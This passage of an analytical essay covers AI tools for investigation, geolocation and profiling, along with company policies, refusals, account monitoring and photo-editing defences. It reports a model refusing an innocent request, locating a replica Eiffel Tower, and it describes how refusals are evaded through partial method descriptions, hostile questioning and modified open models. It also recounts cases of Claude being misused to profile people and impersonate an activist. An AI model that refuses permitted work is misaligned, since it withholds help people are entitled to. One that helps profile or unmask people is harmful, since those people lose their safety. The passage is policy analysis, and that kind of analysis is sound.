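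Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. Another Anthropic job advertisement, for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, describes the job as assessing physical threats to the company and its staff.

This evidence shows that Anthropic watches protests near its executives and keeps track of some individuals. It doesn't show how many of them have made no threat, or that the company uses Claude to unmask anonymous critics. "Pre-crime" is the article's label for what a manager called predictive and preventative work. Anthropic forbids its customers to build dossiers on activists, but in these accounts it hasn't explained what rule its own security team follows.

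The hardest case involves a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police but would not give them the messages. He later said he had been joking, and he faced no charges. If he had meant it and Anthropic had done nothing, the company would have been blamed. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, has some sympathy for companies in that position. He also expects AI companies to report more people who shouldn't be targets as the companies become more hated.

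An AI company can read what its users type, which no outside investigator can do. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the leading AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies". Their access to what users type exposed the operators in Mali and China, and it also brought this man to the attention of the police.

### Three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein

On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that The New York Times built to search the pages. Between February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked it about 4,500 questions. About 60 of the resulting reports focused on particular subjects, and at least 20 of those contributed to published articles.

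Suppose a reporter asks what unreported information the files contain about a certain banker. A language model turns the question into three database queries, which search the released pages, the Times's archive, and headlines from other news organisations. The model then writes a report from the results, citing the document behind each finding. By reading the cited documents, the reporter can see whether the model has confused the banker with a namesake, or claimed that he attended a dinner when he was only invited.

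A reporter can check this more quickly than a chatbot's answer from memory, which might be right but comes with no source to check. The Times also told reporters not to trust the agent's statistics, to treat all of its reports as fallible, and to add original reporting before publishing. Many of the questions that led to no story concerned unproven allegations against living people, and most leads did not hold up when checked.

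Citations let a reporter check what the agent found, but not what it missed. Documents often appeared more than once in the release, so the Times built a tool to flag duplicates. The example query that Nguyen and colleagues print excludes flagged pages. The tool flagged about 630,000 pages, but they estimate that only 28% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 450,000 pages. Some of these were copies of the same page with different parts blacked out, so one copy might show a name that another hides. The Times accepted these errors to avoid giving reporters the same material repeatedly. A reporter could still find a flagged page with a different query, but would first have to suspect that it was there.

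The Times had no comparison group working without the agent, so it is hard to say how many of the 20 stories would have appeared anyway. It is also hard to generalize from this case to small newsrooms, because the Times has the largest newsroom in the United States and several of its teams helped to prepare the files. Cheaper tools exist. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists offers Datashare, an open-source program for searching leaked documents, and other researchers have shown how newsrooms with few resources can run small models on their own computers. But there is no count of the stories small newsrooms have produced with such tools.

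### Human-rights and conflict investigations

Human-rights investigators need many of the same skills as reporters, and they also need to locate and date videos. In the published accounts of the Minab school strike, people made the main discoveries, and Bellingcat's tests suggest that models are better at finding the right area than the exact spot. For now, AI probably helps these investigators most by narrowing where to look and sorting through more material than they could watch or read.

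Journalists also depend on what other people release or leak. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories revealed what S2T's product could do, after reporters found an S2T brochure in files leaked from the Colombian military. Three years later, Anthropic saw closely matching behaviour in its own records of a customer's account and treated it as independent support for that investigation.

Groups without state power sometimes use these tools on ordinary people rather than to hold the powerful to account. In another of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also had Claude impersonate an activist in conversations with his contacts. The lower price of this kind of work gave the group abilities it didn't have before.

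### How the sides compare

| | Security agencies | Companies | Newsrooms and rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | State records, intercepted messages, purchased data | Data on their own users and staff | Leaks and whatever sources provide |
| Who suffers from an error | Mostly the person named | Mostly the person named | The person named, but also the publisher |
| Duty to verify | Varies by country and is hard to observe | Few outside checks on internal security work | Professional standards, partly backed by defamation law |
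| Exposure to retaliation | Usually low | Usually low | Subpoenas, lawsuits, blocked links, violence |

Users who verify an agent's findings, as newsrooms must, save a smaller share of their costs than users who don't. In the dossier study, investigators cost $284 per case and the cheaper agent cost $16. If a newspaper also spent $600 of a reporter's time (an invented figure) checking each case, switching to the agent would cut its total cost from $884 to $616, or by 30%. An agency that acted on the agent's report without checking it would save 94%.

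Immigration enforcement in the United States shows how a government can seek private data in retaliation against people who identify its agents. On 2 September 2025, the activist group StopICE.net posted a video on Instagram that named a Border Patrol agent. The next day, according to The Intercept's *The Feds Want to Unmask Instagram Accounts That Identified Immigration Agents* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security sent Meta a subpoena for information about that account and others. StopICE.net asked a court to block the subpoena. Activists have to identify agents from what they can see and find, but the department could demand account data from Meta.

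Platforms can also limit what activists publish. TheWrap's *Meta Blocks Instagram and Facebook Users From Posting 'ICE List'* reports that Meta has blocked links to ICE List, a site that names people it identifies as immigration enforcement staff. Meta cited its rules on personal information. Such rules are reasonable because people can be misidentified, like the Missouri gun shop owner whom strangers mistook for an ICE agent. But Hunterbrook asked Meta's own assistant to find immigration agents, among other groups.

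Who gains most from automated investigation seems to depend on the kind of work. When both sides have the same documents, as with the Epstein files, automated reading helps outsiders most, because a lack of staff had held them back. Governments and large platforms probably gain more when the aim is to find or unmask a person, because private data helps so much with that work. Large-scale use is better documented for this second kind of work, although that may partly reflect which organisations have chosen to publish.

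### Sources and whistleblowers

Reporters often depend on sources who would lose their jobs, or worse, if identified. The tools that help reporters can also expose these sources. In one use of the Epstein Files Engine, the agent tried to identify who wrote an anonymous document by finding similar writing elsewhere in the files, where the writer's name was not blacked out. An employer could similarly compare a leaked memo with its staff's emails to try to identify who wrote it.

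An employer's private data can make even a mediocre test of writing style dangerous. Suppose Ilse works for a chain of animal hospitals with 400 employees and sends a newspaper an unsigned account of how it relabels expired medicine. If the chain compares her account with emails from all 400 employees, at the 7.6% error rate of the authorship test described earlier, each match has only a 3% chance of being right. But if the chain can see from its computer logs that only six people opened the stock records she describes, a match among those six has about a 71% chance of being right. The true error rate is probably higher for colleagues who write about the same work, but an employer looking for someone to dismiss may act on the match anyway.

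Without those logs, a newspaper could not judge how exposed she was. It could promise not to name her, but it could not control what other people's agents might infer. Muse named a person whose name news organisations had already withheld.

Reporters and officials who receive complaints can become targets themselves. Anthropic links, with high confidence, one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation compiled files on prominent journalists, 18 members of the European Parliament, and UN human-rights experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm whether anyone received the files. A file on a journalist may also reveal who the journalist talks to.

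A reporter's own AI assistant is another risk. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave in unexpected ways once they have access to someone's personal data. If a reporter connected Muse to an inbox that contained Ilse's messages, it might classify her as an important person in the reporter's life and start a page about her. Reporters can avoid this by keeping such messages away from the agent. They can also paraphrase a source instead of quoting them, which makes the source's writing style harder to match. This would not help Ilse much if the article still contained a detail that only six people could have known.

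## Restricting access and limiting misuse

A reporter who paraphrases a source changes the text before anyone can run an agent on it, and other people could hinder an unwanted search at other stages. Suppose Ilse's former partner wants to use the photo taken from her kitchen window to find out where she lives. An AI company could close his account or train its model to refuse his request. A firm that sells a geolocation tool could refuse him as a customer. The rowing forum could make its pages harder to copy, and Ilse could have edited the photo before she posted it.

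| Point of control | What it can stop | What it blocks by mistake | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Blunt requests from ordinary customers | Someone asking about an old family photo | Users of models without such limits |
| The account | Misuse that shows only across many requests | Reporters and researchers who work in similar ways | People who run a model on their own computers |
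| The specialised tool | Casual use of the most exact tools | Freelancers and volunteers who can't prove what they do | Approved customers who misuse it, and anyone who can manage with a general model |
| The platform that holds the data | Copying a whole forum | Archives and academic studies | The platform itself, and anyone who needs only a few pages |
| The photo or post | Searches with any model | Readers who need the true details, such as fact-checkers | People who already have the original |

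### How exact an answer should be

An AI company can change how its model answers for every customer at once, but it has to decide which questions the model should answer. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces a test of this called VLM-GeoPrivacy, which uses 1,200 real photos, most of them showing people. Annotators answered seven questions about each photo, such as whether the photographer meant to show the place and whether a face was visible. The last question was how much a model should reveal: nothing (or only something very vague), the city or country, or the exact place. Two annotators who labelled the same 200 photos agreed closely on this last question.

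The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo came from and compared how exact the answers were with what the annotators thought fitting.

| Model | Fitting level | Too exact | Not exact enough | Located within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 28.7% |

No model did better than o3. Claude scored almost the same but made the opposite mistake, usually revealing too little.

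Always answering as exactly as possible would do no better, and neither would always refusing. The published error rates imply that giving the exact place was appropriate for at most 39% of the photos, and refusing for at most 35%, so either rule would give the wrong response to most photos. Yang and colleagues give examples of a needless refusal and an answer that was too exact. In the first, a model refused to locate the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas because a person was in the picture. In the second, a model gave the exact site of a protest in Kyiv.

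The models seem capable of better judgments than they usually make. When GPT-5 was given multiple-choice questions and a short guide, it chose the appropriate level of detail for 64.7% of the photos, and in 84.5% of cases it correctly identified what the photographer had meant to share. Showing it three similar examples first also reduced its rate of overly precise answers by 24.9%. Better training could probably close some of the gap, and these models are old enough that newer ones may already have narrowed it.

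A harder problem is that the test has one right answer per photo, whoever is asking. Ilse might ask whether her window photo gives her away, and her former partner might send the model the same photo with the same question. The test's guidelines also favour withholding the location of political protests, to protect the people in the picture. That makes sense if the police are asking, but a fact-checker needs the exact place to check whether a protest video is genuine. Even a model with a perfect score would therefore fail to help some people who have good reasons to ask.

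### What the companies forbid

The companies' written rules address why someone is asking, which the photo can't show. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. It also bans real-time biometric identification in public places. Customers may use the models for national security or intelligence work only if OpenAI reviews and approves it.

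It isn't clear whether OpenAI's rule covers a dossier on Ilse. Her race results and diploma are not private, so the rule applies only if the combination counts as private or sensitive. Courts and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to monitor people's online activities or movements without notice or consent, or to build profiles based on protected or sensitive traits. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a further ban on tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. It also cites a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt held back by Anthropic's rules. Anthropic has made exceptions for back-office tools and some analysis since its earlier policies. Its *Usage Policy Update* explains that the company rewrote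 this part of the policy because customers couldn't tell what it allowed, and that surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring remain restricted.

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It requires a qualified person to review the AI's recommendations in areas such as housing and employment. A company that used Claude to screen tenants would need a qualified reviewer, who might notice that the bankrupt caterer and Ilse are different people.

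The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions, for example for documentary or scientific work, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

Consent is central to all these rules, which works well for Ilse but badly for the official who mocks asylum seekers from an anonymous account, because he would never agree to an investigation. The rules forbid a good deal of investigative journalism if they are read literally, and a looser reading leaves the decision to a model or to a company's staff, who usually know nothing about the case.

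### Why refusals protect so little

Refusals work best when a request looks harmful in itself, and few steps in an investigation do. Compiling a dossier mostly means searching for a name, summarising pages, comparing dates and deciding whether two records concern the same person. Recruiters, librarians and people cleaning up customer lists do all of this too. Summarising profiles was much of the work done by the system that matched LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts. A company whose model refused to summarise profiles would lose a large part of its ordinary business, and a model given only one step may have no information about its purpose.

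A model can also refuse a request and still help with it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) includes 17 requests about targeting individuals, such as monitoring an activist or identifying the owner of an anonymous account. When asked for mass political profiling, ChatGPT described a suitable method, then said it couldn't provide a script to run it. A programmer could probably write the script from the description, so the refusal would mainly stop people who can't program.

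Two studies of AI photo location reached different conclusions about how well refusals hold up against determined users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them critically insufficient. When Yang and colleagues questioned models in a deliberately hostile way, however, the results varied greatly by model. GPT-5 gave too exact a location for 61.1% of the photos, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so for only 9.6%. So a company can make refusals fairly robust to at least one kind of pressure, though Claude's rate was low partly because it was unhelpful about photos it could safely have located.

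No company can enforce refusals on a model it doesn't run. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, change how it behaves and keep using it even if the developer later regrets the release. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) simulated romance scams and found that the leading commercial models' safeguards held, while very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams on their own. Mid-sized open models were capable and easy to misuse, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

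Refusals by AI models probably protect people even less against identification than against romance scams. A romance scam requires lying to the victim, which a model can recognise as harmful, while reading a regatta's results page is innocent. Open models are also already good at identification, as the test with invented interviews showed. A commercial model's refusal can still help Ilse, because her former partner may give up if the app on his phone won't do the search. It would hinder a security agency with its own engineers much less.

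### Watching the account

A company can see patterns in an account that no single request reveals. An old friend might ask once where a nurse lives, but probably wouldn't ask two hundred such questions in a week. Anthropic found the state-linked surveillance operators among its customers by looking at what their accounts did over time.

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even a good detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people trying to find someone they mean to harm (the numbers here are made up). A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 800 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Closing every flagged account would be unfair, so the company needs a milder response, such as having a person review the account or asking the user for identification.

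Identity checks create their own privacy problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data include facial geometry and raises concerns about the identity-checking company Persona. Discord, a chat platform, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected. A separate security incident exposed about 2,500 files. In the example above, more than nine in ten of the people asked for a face scan would have done nothing wrong. Reporters protecting a source have a particular reason to refuse, because the check would link their real name to every question they had asked.

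### Verified access

A company could limit its models' most intrusive abilities to people who first show a good reason to use them, rather than wait for suspicious behaviour. AI companies already do this for cybersecurity, where the same skill helps people find flaws to fix or to exploit. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, security workers who verify their identity get fewer refusals when doing defensive work. Anthropic took a narrower approach that spring with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure important software.

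The comparison with cybersecurity is limited in two ways. A security tester can show a contract with the system's owner, but the person under investigation rarely signs an agreement to be investigated. A company can also repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, whereas if a stranger learns Ilse's address, she can fix the problem only by moving.

Someone would also have to decide who qualifies for access. For researchers, a university ethics board could approve each project. For police, the company could require a case number, a supervisor's approval and, where the law demands one, a warrant. Journalists are harder to vet because many countries don't license them. Employers could vouch for their staff, and press associations could vouch for freelancers, but a government that controls the press association could deny access to freelancers who want to investigate it.

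The log matters as much as the approval, because an approved user can still misuse the tool, for example to look up a former wife. It should record who made each search, when, for which case and what kind of identification the agent attempted. An auditor from outside the company could then check a sample. For a newsroom, though, a full list of targets would reveal its unpublished stories, and a government could demand the list just as the Department of Homeland Security demanded Instagram account data. One solution would be to encrypt the targets' names and give the key to an independent body, which would open an entry only after a complaint and delete the rest after a fixed time.

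Even a careful scheme would exclude some people with good reasons for access. A family looking for a missing son has no press card, and neither does an exile who documents prisons alone. People who want to know what strangers could find out about them would be easy to accommodate, because the company would only have to check that they are searching for themselves. But that check could fail if, for example, a violent partner forced someone to complete it.

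Companies that sell identification tools differ in who they let use them. GeoSpy, a geolocation tool, closed its public version in early 2025 after the news site 404 Media asked about the danger of stalking, but its maker kept selling to police and other organisations. The Shanghai fact-checkers were still able to test GeoSeer on their colleagues' photos. In face matching, Clearview sells mainly to government agencies, while PimEyes lets anyone search.

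Selling only to certain professions keeps out most stalkers, but it doesn't control how approved customers use the results. The officers who arrested a man more than 300 miles from the scene would have qualified by profession under any such scheme. The supplier could therefore attach duties to a licence, such as finding independent evidence before an arrest, and withdraw it from a department that ignored them.

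### Who gets through the gate

The strongest objection to requiring approval for access is that it would favour governments and large newsrooms, which have lawyers to handle the applications. OpenAI's policy already lets agencies seek approval for intelligence work. An agency that fails to get it can run open models on its own computers, as the operators of Mali's surveillance platform did. The New York Times had enough staff to build its own agent for the Epstein files. A local paper with two reporters can do neither, so badly designed restrictions could shut out those who gain most from cheap investigation while barely slowing the organisations most able to abuse it.

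This is a good argument against approving whole institutions, but a weaker one against restricting only certain requests. Anyone could still search a million pages of court records, find where a missile landed or trace who owns a company. The restrictions would apply to finding a private person's home, unmasking a pseudonymous account and inferring a sensitive trait. Small newsrooms would keep the document searches that help them most, while Ilse's former partner would be unable to run the search that threatens her.

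Some reporters would still need the restricted abilities. A freelancer might, for example, need to identify who runs an anonymous account that mocks asylum seekers. A press body could approve each investigation, rather than give the reporter general access, after hearing why the public needs to know and how the reporter will check the match. That would take time and harm some stories, but an editor should be asking the same questions anyway.

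None of these measures binds a state that runs its own system. Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". However, intelligence agencies are often exempt from the relevant laws.

### Testing for intrusive profiling before release

Before releasing a new model, companies already test whether it could help with cyberattacks. Paleka and colleagues propose also testing for intrusive profiling of ordinary people, according to ifanr. A company would then know before launch whether its agent can find out where a stranger lives.

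Of the volunteers in their study, 42% wanted AI assistants to usually refuse, 14% wanted them to usually help, and 44% took neither side. A majority therefore did not want refusal as the normal response, even though many of the volunteers had just read what an agent could find out about them. But people who volunteer for such a study may be less worried than most people about what an agent can find, and nobody asked the relatives who appear in the dossiers.

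A test needs a threshold, or a company can always call the result acceptable. Testers could give untrained people the finished product, $20 of computing and one evening, and ask each to investigate a randomly chosen volunteer. An attempt would succeed if the user correctly found the volunteer's home, a secret account or some other fact that the volunteer had marked beforehand as seriously harmful if revealed. Restrictions would apply if the true success rate could plausibly be 10% or more.

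With 300 volunteers, 20 successes would be enough to trigger the restrictions. The observed rate would be only 6.7%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 4.4% to 10.1%. Using the upper end of the interval puts the burden of proof on the company, which can narrow the interval by paying for a larger test.

The company could still release an agent that crosses the threshold, but with restrictions. It could refuse direct requests for where private people live, watch for accounts that look up many strangers, and limit the agent's most intrusive searches to verified users. If the success rate were 50%, the company might delay the search tools until an outside evaluator had confirmed that these measures worked.

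Restricting a company's product may limit misuse even when an open model can do the same things, because untrained people may get worse results with the open model. An engineer may get similar results from both, but a jealous man with a phone may succeed only with the polished app. Tests should therefore compare how well untrained people do with each. If they did equally well, the company could fairly object that restricting its product would achieve nothing, and the effort would be better spent on platforms and on the posts themselves.

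Existing agents may already exceed the threshold, since more than a quarter of the volunteers thought their dossiers could do serious harm. But researchers built the agent that compiled those dossiers specifically for the task and spent far more than $20 on each one, so the result doesn't show what an untrained person could do with a commercial product. Companies would also have to repeat the test whenever they gave a model new data. For example, a test of the model underlying Meta's Muse would not have shown what the model could do with Facebook and Instagram posts.

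### Limits on bulk copying

A platform can make profiling harder, whichever model the profiler uses, by limiting how many pages each visitor may load, detecting automated visitors and restricting bulk downloads. If the rowing forum had 80,000 pages and allowed each visitor one page every ten seconds, copying the whole forum would take a little over nine days. That limit would hinder Ilse's manager, who doesn't know which of the 20,000 accounts is hers, but it would hardly affect someone who knows her handle and could read her 40 pages of posts in less than seven minutes.

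A well-funded copier can spread the work over many connections, and 100 of them would cut the nine days to about two and a quarter hours. Strict limits can therefore be most reliable at blocking honest visitors, such as an archive that identifies itself or a student studying how rowers talk about injuries. Platforms could give such projects separate access under an agreement, but as with verified access, this raises questions about who qualifies.

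Limiting what strangers can see may work better than slowing them down. The forum could let visitors read any discussion but hide the page that lists everything one account has posted. Ilse's remarks about night shifts and insulin would stay public, but someone would again have to find them one by one. Members use that page to check whether a person selling them a boat has been honest with others, so the forum might keep it visible to longstanding members.

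Platforms won't necessarily restrict themselves, as Muse showed. ifanr argues that platforms should reconsider how long they keep people's data and how much of it they make public, and that the law should cover the large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information. Such a law would apply to the platform's own assistant as well as to outsiders.

### Rewriting posts

Text is harder to anonymise than a table. One older standard for tables, k-anonymity, requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on the facts an outsider might know. With k = 5, a table might list Ilse only as a woman in her thirties who works in health care, as long as at least four other people in it fit that description. A forum post has no columns to make less specific, and almost any phrase in it could identify her.

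Removing names and places therefore helps only a little, since GPT-4 could still guess Reddit users' traits from comments cleaned this way. A better method has a model act as the attacker and guess the writer's traits from the post. A second pass rewrites the phrases that led to the guesses, and the two steps repeat until the guesses fail. For example, Ilse might write that she gets her cat's insulin at staff price and injects it after her night shift. The rewritten post would say she gets the medicine at a discount and gives it to the cat when she comes home.

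The new version no longer suggests that Ilse is a veterinary nurse who works nights. It is also less useful to other owners of diabetic cats, who might have searched for "insulin" or wanted to know how she manages the injections around her shifts. Ilse can weigh privacy against usefulness for herself when she writes the post, but a company that publishes thousands of interviews has to do so for everyone interviewed. It may also underestimate how much identifying detail remains, as happened with Anthropic's interviews.

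### Editing photos

The newest image defences change the clues that models rely on. Two separate groups published systems called GeoCloak in autumn 2026. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *GeoCloak* that the decisive clue is often tiny, such as a floor sign in Khmer script that places a photo in Cambodia. In their system, the user supplies the photo and its true location, and an agent finds the clues, edits them, and tries to work out where the edited photo was taken. It repeats this until it fails to find the right place or reaches a set number of rounds. It undoes any edit that changes the main objects in the picture.

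The other system, from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need the true location. It picks one influential clue and makes three versions of the photo, one with the clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading clue added. It keeps the version that moves a model's guess furthest from the model's original guess. The system tries a misleading clue because removal alone often fails. In one example, a model still placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, after the most obvious shopfront was removed, because it could rely on the rest of the scene. Adding a plaque commemorating the Cuban writer José Martí moved the guess to Florida.

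*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system called GeoShift, which chooses a false location with similar terrain and buildings, then edits several small clues so that they all point there.

| Defence | Model trying to locate the photo | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak by Wu and colleagues | Five models, several methods | Right city | 41.2% | 9.9% |
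| GeoCloak by Wu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right city | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| GeoCloak by Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Right city | 32.2% | 9.5% |
| GeoCloak by Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Right street | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| GeoShift by Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| GeoShift by Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Within 1 km | 17.0% | 2.5% |

The systems were tested on different photos, so the table can't be used to tell which is best. Each prevented roughly 70% to 85% of the correct answers. They hide a photo's street much better than its country. GPT-5 still named the right country for 83% of the photos Xu and colleagues had edited, down from 99% before editing.

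Another approach leaves the visible clues in place and makes subtle changes throughout the image so that the model gets the location wrong. Simple random noise is useless for this, and in one test GPT-5 found the right street slightly more often after the researchers added it. Wang and colleagues change an image generator's internal representation of the photo instead of individual pixels, and report that fewer than 5% of location guesses were then correct to within 1 km. Earlier methods of this kind can spoil the picture. Human viewers rated the quality of photos from the first GeoCloak described above at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 2.63 and 2.53 for two older methods.

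Protecting a photo with that system costs a median of $0.32 and takes 8.3 minutes. Few people will wait that long before posting an ordinary photo, but Ilse might before posting the view from her window. If she uses a commercial model, she has to send the company the original photo and her exact location. Wu and colleagues offer a version that runs on open models for people who don't want to share that information.

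Someone who posts often needs more protection than these figures suggest. If Ilse posts 20 edited photos from around her home, and a model has a 3.8% chance of locating each one to within a kilometre, it has a 54% chance of locating at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker wouldn't know which answer was right, but two answers in the same neighbourhood would be a strong hint if the others were scattered across the world.

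False clues can also hurt other people. GeoShift chooses a real location, so a former partner who believes the edited photo may turn up on a stranger's street. A fact-checker who receives an edited photo of an explosion may place it in the wrong city. Removing or blurring a clue avoids most of this danger but protects less well, so a photo app that offers false clues could label the picture as altered without showing which part changed. The label would warn the fact-checker, but it would also give the former partner a reason to distrust the photo.

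Shi and colleagues found that attackers who expected edited clues did somewhat better, though the defence still prevented most exact answers. Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because Ilse has to choose her edits using the models available on the day she posts. Anyone who saves the photo can try again with every later model, and she can't edit their copy.
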